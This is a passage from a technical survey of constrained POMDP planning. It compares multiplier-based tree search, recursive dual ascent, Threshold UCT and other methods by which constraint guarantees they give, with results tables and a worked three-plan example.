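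*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) shows that using one multiplier λ for the whole tree can make the search short-sighted. Suppose the budget is 1 and there are three plans: a cautious one with reward 0 and cost 0, a moderate one with reward 4 and cost 1, and a risky one with reward 10 and cost 2. Their scores are 0, 4 − λ and 10 − 2λ. The moderate plan scores below the risky plan if λ is less than 6 and below the cautious plan if λ is more than 4, so no multiplier leads the search to it, although it is the best single plan within the budget.

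They therefore give each history its own multiplier. It starts at the value of the preceding history's multiplier and then responds to whether the estimated cost from that point on exceeds the budget that remains. In the test with the cliff, the search spent 63% of its simulations on the best first step, up from 49%, and chose that step in 82% of runs instead of 65%. These are the overall results, with the single multiplier first in each pair:

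| Problem | Budget | Average cost | Runs over budget | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind a door | 0.9 | 0.66, 0.30 | 59%, 27% | −4.8, −16.2 |
| Cliff beyond the light | 0.1 | 0.092, 0.017 | 10%, 2% | 30.3, 28.0 |
| Underground carbon storage | 0 | 0.001, 0.001 | 80%, 90% | 3.90, 3.93 |

In the first two problems, the single multiplier already kept the average cost within the budget, which is all the constraint requires. The new method mainly reduces the share of individual runs that exceed the budget, and in the tiger problem it gives up a lot of reward to do so. The same distinction between average cost and the cost of each run applies to the three plans above. If only the average matters, a fair lottery between the cautious and risky plans is better than the moderate plan, with an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 5. A single multiplier is then the right choice, provided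 the controller can randomize between the plans that tie. If every run has to stay within the budget, the moderate plan is better.

*Threshold UCT* (2024) replaces the single multiplier with Pareto curves, which show the best reward for each level of cost, and uses them both to guide the search and to choose the action. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) changes the constraint to limit expected future cost after every possible history, in models where the controller sees the state. This constraint can be very strict. If stakeholder 1 in the two-district example had to expect at least 0.4 from every point onward, the crew could never settle permanently in B.

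### Which methods guarantee the constraint

| Method | What it guarantees about the expected cost |
|---|---|
| Window model, limit tightened by δ(l) and solved exactly | within the true limit, if κ is known |
| Window model, original limit, solved exactly | at most δ(l) above the limit |
| Primal-dual learning on windows | a bound for the average of all policies tried, but not for the last one |
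| Linear program on a grid of beliefs | nothing |
| Tree search with multipliers | within the limit only as the search continues indefinitely |

Methods that improve a policy step by step often satisfy the budget constraint only once they converge, so stopping early can leave a policy that violates it. A survey by Helmeczi and colleagues covers seven methods, including their own, and only two of them guarantee a policy that satisfies the constraint.

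*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) avoids multipliers and keeps only safe actions in the search tree. Whenever the search stops, the chosen action is safe according to the futures explored so far, but the tree may omit dangers that the search has not yet sampled.

When a method gives no guarantee, the planner can test its policy in simulation. Zaccaria and colleagues did this for the belief-tracking policy in the gridworld. The average cost over 50,000 new runs was 0.684. Adding a margin of about two standard errors raises it to 0.688, just below the limit of 0.692. If a policy fails the test, the planner can lower the budget in the program and solve again, as Poupart and colleagues suggest, until the simulated cost is within the original limit.
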